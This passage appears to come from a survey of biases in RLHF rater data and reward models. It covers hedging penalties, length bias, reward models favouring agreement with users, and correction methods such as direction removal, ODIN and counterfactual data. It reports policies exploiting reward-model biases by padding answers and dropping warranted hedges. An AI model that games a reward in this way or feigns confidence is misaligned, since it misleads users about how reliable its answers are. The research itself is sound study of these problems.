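Readers may also differ in how much they penalise hedging. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers worded with different degrees of confidence and estimate how confident the AI seemed to be that each answer was right. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher estimates for the least confident wording than speakers of the other languages did. Japanese speakers gave the lowest estimates for the most confident wording. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers in every language, so some of these differences may come from its phrasing rather than from the readers. Terranova and colleagues also cite *Humans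 overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) as arguing that reliance on AI varies with culture.

### Why raters may mark down doubt

Raters have little time to check answers. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence for each pair of quality scores, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. That leaves less than a minute and a half to read a prompt, which might be a whole news article, and score two responses. Workers who marked errors earned twice as much per pair and were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but even they spent under three minutes on a pair. At that speed, it is tempting to judge whether a text is true by how sure it sounds.

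A rater's general impression of an answer can also affect their judgements about particular faults. As a check on attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a response with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The replacement would look irrelevant, but should have been no more likely to contain false statements or contradict itself. Workers marked it down for those faults as well. They may have decided that it was bad and then found reasons. If a hedge makes a poor first impression, it could similarly lower a rater's opinion of everything that follows.

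Raters also judge an answer without having to act on it. A hedge is useful later, when the reader checks a doubtful claim and avoids a mistake. In the trivia game, players lost a point whenever they relied on a wrong answer, and they saw the result immediately, so they learned how useful Marvin's hedges were. A rater who picks a confident falsehood usually loses nothing and never finds out it was false. For the quality scores, workers were even instructed to imagine being a user and say how happy they would be with the response, which describes their reaction on reading it.

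These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them against one another. The remedy also depends on the explanation. More time and a search engine would make it easier for raters to check answers, but wouldn't let them see what a user does next.

### Disagreement over length and intent

An average preference can hide much disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They did not count a pair as divergent if everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Even so, raters preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset.

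To find out why, three of the researchers read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, of which a pair could have several:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both. When one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Raters may still prefer longer answers on average, but many individuals don't, or don't for that question. Raters also split over unclear requests, because each answer can be a good reply to a different reading of the prompt. The researchers inferred these causes from the pairs, and the raters themselves might have given other reasons.

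Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models score two answers about as far apart when raters disagree as when they agree, even if training used every rater's vote instead of only the majority's. Ideally, answers that divide people would get nearly equal scores. One large public model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave its preferred answer an average 76% chance of winning on pairs that most people had called a tie, compared with 84% where people agreed. The earlier example of 60 raters in 100 assumed a reward model that reproduces the split exactly. If a real one turns 60–40 into something like 80–20, the policy has a larger gap to exploit before optimisation begins.

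### Inconsistent judgements by the same person

Some recorded preferences may be too unstable to count as preferences. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, 20% of these pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and scored that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the annotator had no opinion about it. The same person might reasonably find other answers, such as a neutral one about whether Kanye West is a good role model, balanced one day and evasive the next.

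Random choices would weaken any bias in the data. If a quarter of raters chose at random and the rest split 60–40 against hedges, the overall split would be 57.5–42.5. But inconsistency isn't always random. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues studied harm and contested values, not length or hedging. Raters with no real opinion might rely on whatever is easiest to see, such as which answer is longer, which would strengthen a length bias rather than weaken it.

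Working conditions might bias many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress changes which answers raters reward, and that collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the effect. They describe how to test this but report no results.

### What developers tell raters to prefer

Raters also follow instructions, and recent ones address some of these problems. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 people. Raters score overall helpfulness first, then consider correctness and completeness, then clarity. Under the guidelines, verbosity should usually have "no direct impact" on the ranking. Irrelevant detail counts against clarity and missing information counts against completeness, so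 length itself should only break ties. If a question is ambiguous or has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty. They can use a search engine and must justify their choices in writing.

These rules are the opposite of a crude preference for long, confident answers, but it is unclear whether raters manage to follow them. Someone who honestly tries to ignore length may still find a longer answer more complete. The high agreement in the data doesn't show whether raters follow the rules either. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89 out of 1, but only after keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarding pairs that still showed large disagreement. For the older HelpSteer2, they report 0.88 after similar filtering. Zhang and colleagues, who kept all of HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, calculated 0.39.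 The 0.88 and 0.39 are based on different labels, but much of the difference probably comes from filtering out disagreement.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic, by contrast, selected raters for its 2022 work on RLHF mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by agreement. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in data that included these conversations, so their result may not carry over to a dataset like HelpSteer3, whose guidelines reward admitting uncertainty where it is warranted.

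The guidelines do, however, reward completeness. A response earns full marks for correctness only if it includes every necessary detail and finishes any task the prompt sets. If a student writes "Solve 3x + 5 = 20", a rater who follows these rules should place the worked solution well above the hint, whatever the rater thinks of hints. The guidelines allow that a clarifying question is sometimes the best reply, and also note that the conversation may continue. But a clarifying question gets information the assistant needs to finish the task, and the guidelines make no similar exception for hints, which leave the task to the student. To prefer the hint, a rater would have to infer from the prompt that the student wanted to learn the method.

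## Tests of reward models with matched pairs

Reward models are easy to test with matched pairs because, unlike raters, they always give the same answer the same score, and they can score thousands of answers cheaply. If a reward model scores "x = 5" above "I think x is 5", it favours the plain statement, at least for that question. Repeating the comparison over many questions gives a win rate for each version.

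A win rate shows how consistently a reward model prefers a feature, but not how strongly. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 to the score of every unhedged answer. If two versions are otherwise identical, the unhedged one scores higher every time, even though a gap of 0.01 corresponds to raters choosing it only 50.25% of the time. To measure strength, researchers can check whether the feature outweighs something more important, such as correctness.

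The main studies of this kind test length and hedging but not completeness, which is harder to isolate.

### Long and short answers to maths problems

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five public reward models. The oldest, from the OpenAssistant project, uses the language model DeBERTa. Of the four newer models, three come from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). One of the Skywork models led the main public leaderboard for reward models at the time.

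To test the effect of length, the researchers used school maths problems, where a longer explanation doesn't change whether the answer is right. For each problem they collected a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had a language model expand the correct solution, to 477 words on average. A reward model that ignores length should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is in its original or expanded form.

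| Reward model | Short correct solution beats incorrect one | Long correct solution beats incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

When the solutions were about equally long, DeBERTa did no better than chance. It looked much more accurate when the correct solution was longer, so it was evidently responding to length. The newer models had the opposite problem. AllenAI's model scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one 44% of the time. Developers had trained these models on data chosen to remove the preference for wordy answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such training can overcorrect.

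Flaws in the expanded solutions may partly explain the result. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote them under instructions to explain each step thoroughly and make the solution at least two to three times longer. It may have introduced mistakes or tedious repetition, which a good judge should penalize. Such flaws would justify a lower score for the long solution, but a correct solution should still score higher than an incorrect one.

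### Wrong answers with and without a hedge

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues used questions from four datasets covering maths, reasoning and general knowledge. They presented each answer both as "The answer is ..." and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". The table shows results averaged over the four datasets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer unhedged | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
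|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 9.4 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 27.1 points |

All five reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. The last column shows that this preference can outweigh correctness. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the maths questions, Skywork Llama 8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

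The AllenAI model behaved differently on PlausibleQA, the dataset with the most believable wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged form of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time. It preferred the unhedged form of a correct answer on 85% of the questions it otherwise got right, but on only 24% of those it got wrong. The gap was much smaller for Skywork Llama 8B, at 99% and 87%.

A reward model's response to hedges also depends on its training data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model further on a control set in which the chosen answers were longer and contained more hedges than the rejected ones. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedge words rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen answers also differed in other ways, including their use of exclamation marks, so this is weaker evidence than a matched pair would give.

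### What the ideal order should be

Fein and colleagues judge the reward models against a standard. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and +U the addition of a hedge. A reward model capable of the task should give scores in this order:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

An obvious objection is that this gives the highest score to a lucky guess, provided the guesser sounds sure. But a policy in training doesn't know which guesses will be lucky. Suppose it has an answer with probability p of being right, and only has to decide whether to hedge. Its average reward is

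without a hedge: p × r(C) + (1 − p) × r(I)

with a hedge: p × r(C+U) + (1 − p) × r(I+U)

Let a = r(C) − r(C+U), the reward lost by hedging a correct answer, and b = r(I+U) − r(I), the reward gained by hedging a wrong one. If both are positive, leaving out the hedge raises expected reward only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than b/(a + b). With scores of 3, 2, −1 and −3, for example, a is 1 and b is 2, so the policy should hedge any answer that is less than two-thirds likely to be right. Below that threshold, some unhedged guesses will still earn full reward, but guessing without hedging loses more on wrong answers, on average, than it gains on correct ones.

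The order is therefore a sound standard for training if the first and last inequalities are strict. In most of the tests, however, b was negative, because the unhedged wrong answer scored higher than the hedged one. Hedging then lowers the reward whether the answer is right or wrong, so a policy that maximises this reward should never hedge, however likely its answer is to be wrong.

Using a score that penalizes hedging as a reward trains the policy to leave out hedges even when it is uncertain. The lower score might still be reasonable when the reward model can't verify an answer, because hedged answers are wrong more often in ordinary text, though not in this test.

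The standard's order alone doesn't set the threshold, which should probably be higher for medical advice than for a pub quiz, and it doesn't include "I don't know" as an answer. The standard also treats all hedges alike, but "I'm not entirely sure" is a fairly strong one, and a milder hedge might have lowered the score less.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct these biases without retraining the reward models. As a reward model reads an answer, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The scoring layer uses the activations for the last token. The method relies on the idea that a feature such as hedging corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. It works as follows:

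1. Run the reward model on matched pairs, and record the last token's activations, h, for each hedged and unhedged answer.
2. Subtract the average for the unhedged answers from the average for the hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction, p.
3. For a new answer, calculate p·h, which measures how far its activations point in that direction.
4. Replace h with h − α(p·h)p, and calculate the score from the result. Setting α to 1 removes the direction completely, while a smaller value removes part of it.

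Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then p·h = 2, and the new activations are (0.8, −0.6), which have no component along p. If the scoring layer is linear with weights w, the score changes by −α(p·h)(w·p). The correction therefore adds a penalty or bonus proportional to how strongly the activations represent the feature.

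For length, the researchers built the direction from long and short correct solutions. Removing it raised AllenAI's accuracy on the long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, and Skywork Qwen 8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. A successful correction should produce this drop, because DeBERTa's earlier accuracy came from length. Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy rose by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

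For hedging, the average loss of accuracy fell from 22.6 points to about zero. But the correction also weakened the preference for unhedged correct answers, which is part of the ideal order. On questions the newer models could answer, they had preferred the unhedged form of the correct answer 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. After the correction, they preferred it 56% to 77% of the time.

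The researchers also tested calibration by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers. A well-calibrated reward model should favour higher confidence on questions it gets right than on questions it gets wrong. For Skywork Qwen 8B, removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation between preferred confidence and accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork Llama 8B, complete removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to find the right strength for each model.

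The corrections did little damage to general performance. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores a good answer above worse ones, average accuracy was 70.1% before any correction and 69.3% after several corrections at once. The statistical test ruled out only losses of five points or more, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, but no model lost much more than two points.

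The method failed when applied to agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues built a direction from answers that accepted or rejected a user's suggestion, and removed it. On one dataset, this reduced how often Skywork Qwen 8B abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted the user's correct answer when its own was wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, AllenAI's model became worse in both respects.

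The direction represents agreement in general, which is useful when the user is right. Telling helpful agreement from harmful agreement requires knowing whether the user is right, and that information may not lie along any single direction. Simple classifiers trained on the activations to separate helpful from harmful agreement scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers separating long answers from short ones scored between 0.84 and 1.00.

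### Rewriting an answer twice

In the length test, a language model had rewritten only the long solution. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* why this can mislead. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to begin with a consonant. The first letter should not affect the reward, but the rewritten reviews scored higher because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

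Their solution is to rewrite the answer again, restoring the original feature, and to compare the two rewritten versions. Rewriting removes the typos from both versions, so the corrections no longer affect the comparison. With this method, the estimated effect of the first letter stayed close to zero however many typos they added. When they applied the method to leading reward models of the time, they found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested.

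The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions. This is plausible for typos but less so for length. Lengthening an answer adds material and shortening it removes some, so a request to change the length and "nothing else" can't be followed exactly.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to study five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and produced the two rewritten versions of each answer. Four reward models scored these versions, and three people judged each pair. The judges were paid online workers for every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions were technical.

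The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. With about 100 questions, the models' figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from an even split. The gap between the models and people is clearer, and people's choices suggest that they don't favour length for its own sake, at least when GPT-4o adds the extra words.

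The models preferred the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it at about the same rate. This preference may be undesirable, but it isn't an error in predicting human choices. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%, so the models overvalued jargon even though they chose it less than half the time.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human judgements. For length, the published agreement rate implies that the judges were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, compared with about 22 if the three judges had tossed coins. Even a reward model that had learned the average preference perfectly would often disagree with such thin majorities.

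### From training data to reward models

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data for all four reward models. When only one answer was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

The 65.5% and 89.5% preferences for lists measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that training strengthened the preference. The first figure counts choices between answers that differed in many ways. The second counts how often a list scored higher when little else had changed, and a small, consistent bonus is enough to put the list ahead in nearly all such comparisons. People also chose lists more often in the matched pairs than in the training data, probably because the difference was easier to see.

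The correlations are better evidence that the models rely too much on these features, because the researchers calculated them for people and models on the same edited pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The human average combines a positive correlation for lists with negative ones for other features, so it doesn't show that people disliked all five.

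If biased pairs cause the problem, adding pairs with the opposite pattern might solve it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen one unchanged. They trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these altered pairs for each feature. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary comparisons.

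After retraining, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in scores on the original RewardBench. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, the only two features for which it was statistically clear. For length, the models chose the longer version less often, but their disagreement with people fell by just 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. For lists, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because of another kind of overcorrection, in which retraining discouraged a format that people liked.

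A reward model trained on the altered pairs could also learn to penalise GPT-4o's way of padding instead of padding in general, because GPT-4o's additions always appear in the losing answer. The test wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o produced the test pairs too.

### Why the results on length differ

The two studies seem to contradict each other on length. Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models penalise long answers, while Bharadwaj and colleagues found a mild preference for them. Some of the difference probably comes from the reward models they tested. Both studies included Skywork models, but Fein and colleagues used a later generation whose developers had worked harder to remove length bias.

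Further measurements by Fein and colleagues show that the tasks and the edits also matter. This table gives the correlation between reward and length in three collections of unedited answers. The first column pools answers to different prompts from RewardBench 2. The other two compare 64 answers to the same prompt, with everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval test set in one column and school maths problems in the other.

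| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Everyday instructions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

In maths, the newer models' scores hardly depend on ordinary differences in length. The models gave lower scores to solutions after Llama had padded them to almost three times their original length, which suggests that the padding affected the scores more than the length did. On everyday instructions, the Skywork models give slightly higher scores to longer answers, much as their predecessors did in the other study. These are correlations, so longer answers may have scored higher because they were better.

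Other reports also give mixed evidence on whether reward models prefer longer answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* reports a correlation of 0.34 between a reward model's preferences and response length on ordinary preference pairs. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model that, for a question about the capital of Italy, scored "Rome" above both "It is Rome" and "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". This is only one question, and it is of a kind where extra words are least useful.

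A correction can therefore help on one task and do harm on another. Correcting with the length direction from the maths problems lowered DeBERTa's correlation on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. The same procedure, meant to stop AllenAI's model from penalising long solutions, raised that model's correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. Whether the increase made the model worse depends on how much of the correlation reflected quality.

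### From a corrected reward model to a trained policy

A test on fixed answers doesn't show how a policy will change when it trains on the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for attempts to remove a bias. In their construction, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the correction deletes the length term. The starting model's answers follow a normal distribution. If k is the strength of optimisation, deleting the length term changes the trained policy's averages as follows:

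change in confidence = −k × Cov(length, confidence)

change in true quality = −k × Cov(length, true quality)

The covariances are taken across the starting model's own answers. If its longer answers tend to sound less confident, the first covariance is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the trained policy sound more confident. If its longer answers tend to be better, removing that reward makes the policy worse.

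Benchmarks usually contain answers from other sources, so they can't be used to measure these covariances. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models for which the same correction gets identical test results but leads to four different outcomes. In one, quality improves and confidence stays the same, while in another, quality falls and confidence changes. These cases can't be distinguished by testing only on the benchmark's answers, even with a perfect measure of quality. They can be distinguished by measuring the trained policies' quality and other features, but none of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all the necessary measurements.

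Best-of-N, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of several answers to the same prompt, is a check that takes less computation. One earlier method estimates the general relationship between length and reward across all prompts and subtracts it. For the same five reward models, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all the everyday instructions were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N compares, the four newer models favoured shorter ones after this correction. When AllenAI's model chose the best of 64 maths solutions, the method lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

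Removing a direction worked better. According to Fein and colleagues, it made four reward models better at choosing answers to everyday instructions and made AllenAI's worse. In maths, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, and none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points.

Even best-of-N results may not predict how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark chose better answers to coding and maths questions. But *RewardBench 2* reports that some reward models did well on its own benchmark and in best-of-N, yet produced weaker policies when used with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. These reward models came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*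 (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

One likely reason is that best-of-N can only choose among answers the starting model already writes, while reinforcement learning can make rare answers common and exploit a small remaining bias. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives an example from reasoning training, where the reward came from a model that predicts success rather than human preference. In four runs that differed only in how much length correction they applied, response length changed by −35.2% with no correction, −4.2% and +12.8% with partial correction, and +33.6% with full correction. Neither shortening nor lengthening the responses made them more likely to be correct.

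## Training experiments on response length

Singhal and colleagues ran the founding experiment on how training changes the length of a policy's answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, using three datasets: WebGPT (human choices between long answers to general questions), Stack (upvotes) and RLCD (pairs written by a language model).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
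| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The human labels favour longer answers only slightly, but the rewards correlate strongly with length, even among eight answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT, the reward model matched 61.5% of the human choices, not much better than the 55.7% matched by always picking the longer answer.

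Longer answers were not always worse. On a WebGPT prompt about which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added well over a hundred words of partly wrong explanation about magnetic forces and the other three options.

### Reward gained within length bands

To find out how much of the extra reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the two models within each band. Here is a simplified version with two bands and 100 answers from each model:

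| Band | Starting model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 answers, mean reward 0 | 20 answers, mean reward 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long | 20 answers, mean reward 1.00 | 80 answers, mean reward 1.05 | 0.05 |
| All answers | Mean reward 0.20 | Mean reward 0.85 | 0.65 |

In this example, the mean reward rises by 0.65, but answers of the same length score only 0.05 higher than before. About 8% of the gain therefore comes from higher scores within length bands, and the rest comes from writing more answers in the long band. On WebGPT, the actual gain was 0.82, of which 0.02 came from within length bands.

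The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because training made the answers so long that few fell in the same length band as the starting model's answers. Singhal and colleagues repeated the calculation with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, and found that 15% of the gain remained. Stack's high figure should also be read with caution, because its starting answers were already near the limit of about 256 tokens and had little room to grow.

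The calculation also counts everything else that changes when answers move to a longer band as an effect of length. If longer answers explain more, some of the reward attributed to length is for the explanation.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is the target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 156 tokens received a reward of 1 and one of 78 tokens received 0.5, regardless of content. The table shows how often each method beat the starting model, with mean length in tokens in brackets.

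| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length reward without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight starting answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance, so a reward model trained on thousands of preferences had no measurable advantage over a formula that does not use content.

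The judges, OpenAI language models prompted to imitate human annotators, may rate longer answers higher, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, training with the length reward added only 18 tokens on average, and the answers won 56% of comparisons. Keeping the longest of eight answers added 41 tokens, but those answers won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. If so, training for length improved the answers indirectly.

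DPO also lengthened WebGPT answers, from 100 to 164 tokens, so the pattern was not specific to PPO. It did depend on what the raters had judged. A reward model trained on choices about harmlessness gave longer answers lower scores (a correlation of about −0.3), perhaps because refusals are short and usually harmless. Training on that reward model did not lengthen the answers.

### A few easy pairs

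Singhal and colleagues examined why reward models rely so heavily on length when the labels favour it only slightly. They trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded, for each pair, how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected one's. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the models had learned almost nothing from them. When the models ranked a pair with high confidence, they usually scored the longer answer higher, whether the ranking was correct or not.

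The model thus seems to have learned a rule from a small number of easy pairs and applied it elsewhere. This would also explain why correcting the overall imbalance isn't always enough. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate. Current reward models are far better, and *One Bias After Another* found that some now penalise wordy answers, so the 2023 correlations no longer describe them.

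Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found a related weakness in reward models built on Qwen and Llama. When the researchers replaced each prompt with the words "empty prompt", the models still favoured the same answer in 88% to 92% of pairs. Using an unrelated prompt made little more difference. A reward model that barely uses the question has to score answers mainly on their own features, and length is the easiest of these to detect.

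### Corrections that take length out of the reward

Length is often a legitimate part of quality. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a request to "Explain to me like I'm five", which usually calls for a fuller answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which calls for a direct one. A correction that stops rewarding length without accounting for this difference may make answers shorter and the reward model less accurate.

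The simplest correction is to balance the data. The developer deletes surplus pairs until, for example, the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer in as many pairs as it is 20 tokens shorter. Singhal and colleagues found that this clearly worked only on Stack, where the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

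Adding pairs in which the rejected answer came from a different prompt gave steadier results. These pairs make the reward model's score depend on whether an answer fits the question. On WebGPT, they halved the correlation between length and reward, to 0.35, and raised accuracy by one point.

Penalising length during training worked badly. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward stopped improving. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary RLHF. Balancing and penalties do not address the objection that some answers need to be long, because both treat an extra paragraph the same way whether or not the question needs it.

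In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. They gave it two scoring layers, or heads, and trained the sum of their scores to predict the raters' choices. An extra loss term pushed one head's scores to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone. On the OpenAssistant data, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

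The corrected model still tended to pick longer answers, despite the correlation of zero. It picked the answer raters had preferred 82.4% of the time when that was the longer one, and 45.4% of the time when it was the shorter one. Since raters had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, the corrected model must have picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% before the correction. The correlation probably doesn't reflect this because it pools answers to different prompts, whereas each choice is between two answers to the same prompt.

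ODIN measures only linear relationships between length and reward, and the real relationship may be curved. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. The resulting curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. Their method, FiMi-RM, trains the reward model to predict the raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve's predictions, and refits the curve as the reward model changes.

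With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer and fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where they preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. By the same calculation as for ODIN, this reward model picked the longer answer in about 57% of pairs, down from 65%, while the raters picked it in 58%. The model therefore seems to reflect the raters' preference for longer answers and no longer exaggerate it.

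Both methods risk under-rewarding useful detail. If good answers to a kind of question tend to be longer, a reward that must not correlate with length can't fully reflect their quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section, noting that people often prefer thorough answers and sometimes ask for them.

### Corrections that let length count

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, address the objection by treating detail as content. They had GPT-4o mini make some edits that changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler, and others that kept the length but made the content worse, for example by removing a specific fact.

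Suppose the reward model prefers a long answer, A, to a short one, B. The researchers shorten A to the length of B without changing its meaning. If the model now prefers B, they conclude that it had preferred A for its length, and they add a training pair that labels B as better than the shortened A. They also add pairs that label the original A as better than a version of the same length with worse content. After this training, the model still gives an answer a higher score for containing more information, but not for repetition.

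For 47% of a sample of 49,861 pairs, the preference reversed in most of the edited comparisons. This figure can't be taken as an estimate for preference data in general, because Kim and colleagues kept only pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and took the initial preferences from a reward model rather than the human labels. The method also depends on how well the answers are edited. If shortening A removed something useful, the preference for B was correct, and the new pair trains the reward model to undervalue A. A classifier checked that the edits preserved the meaning, but it can miss small losses.

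The corrected reward model was much less biased than the original but still weak. When Chatbot Arena users had preferred a clearly shorter answer, it agreed with them 49% of the time, up from 25%. It averaged 50.6% on the original RewardBench, up from 48.6%, which is about the score expected from guessing between two options.

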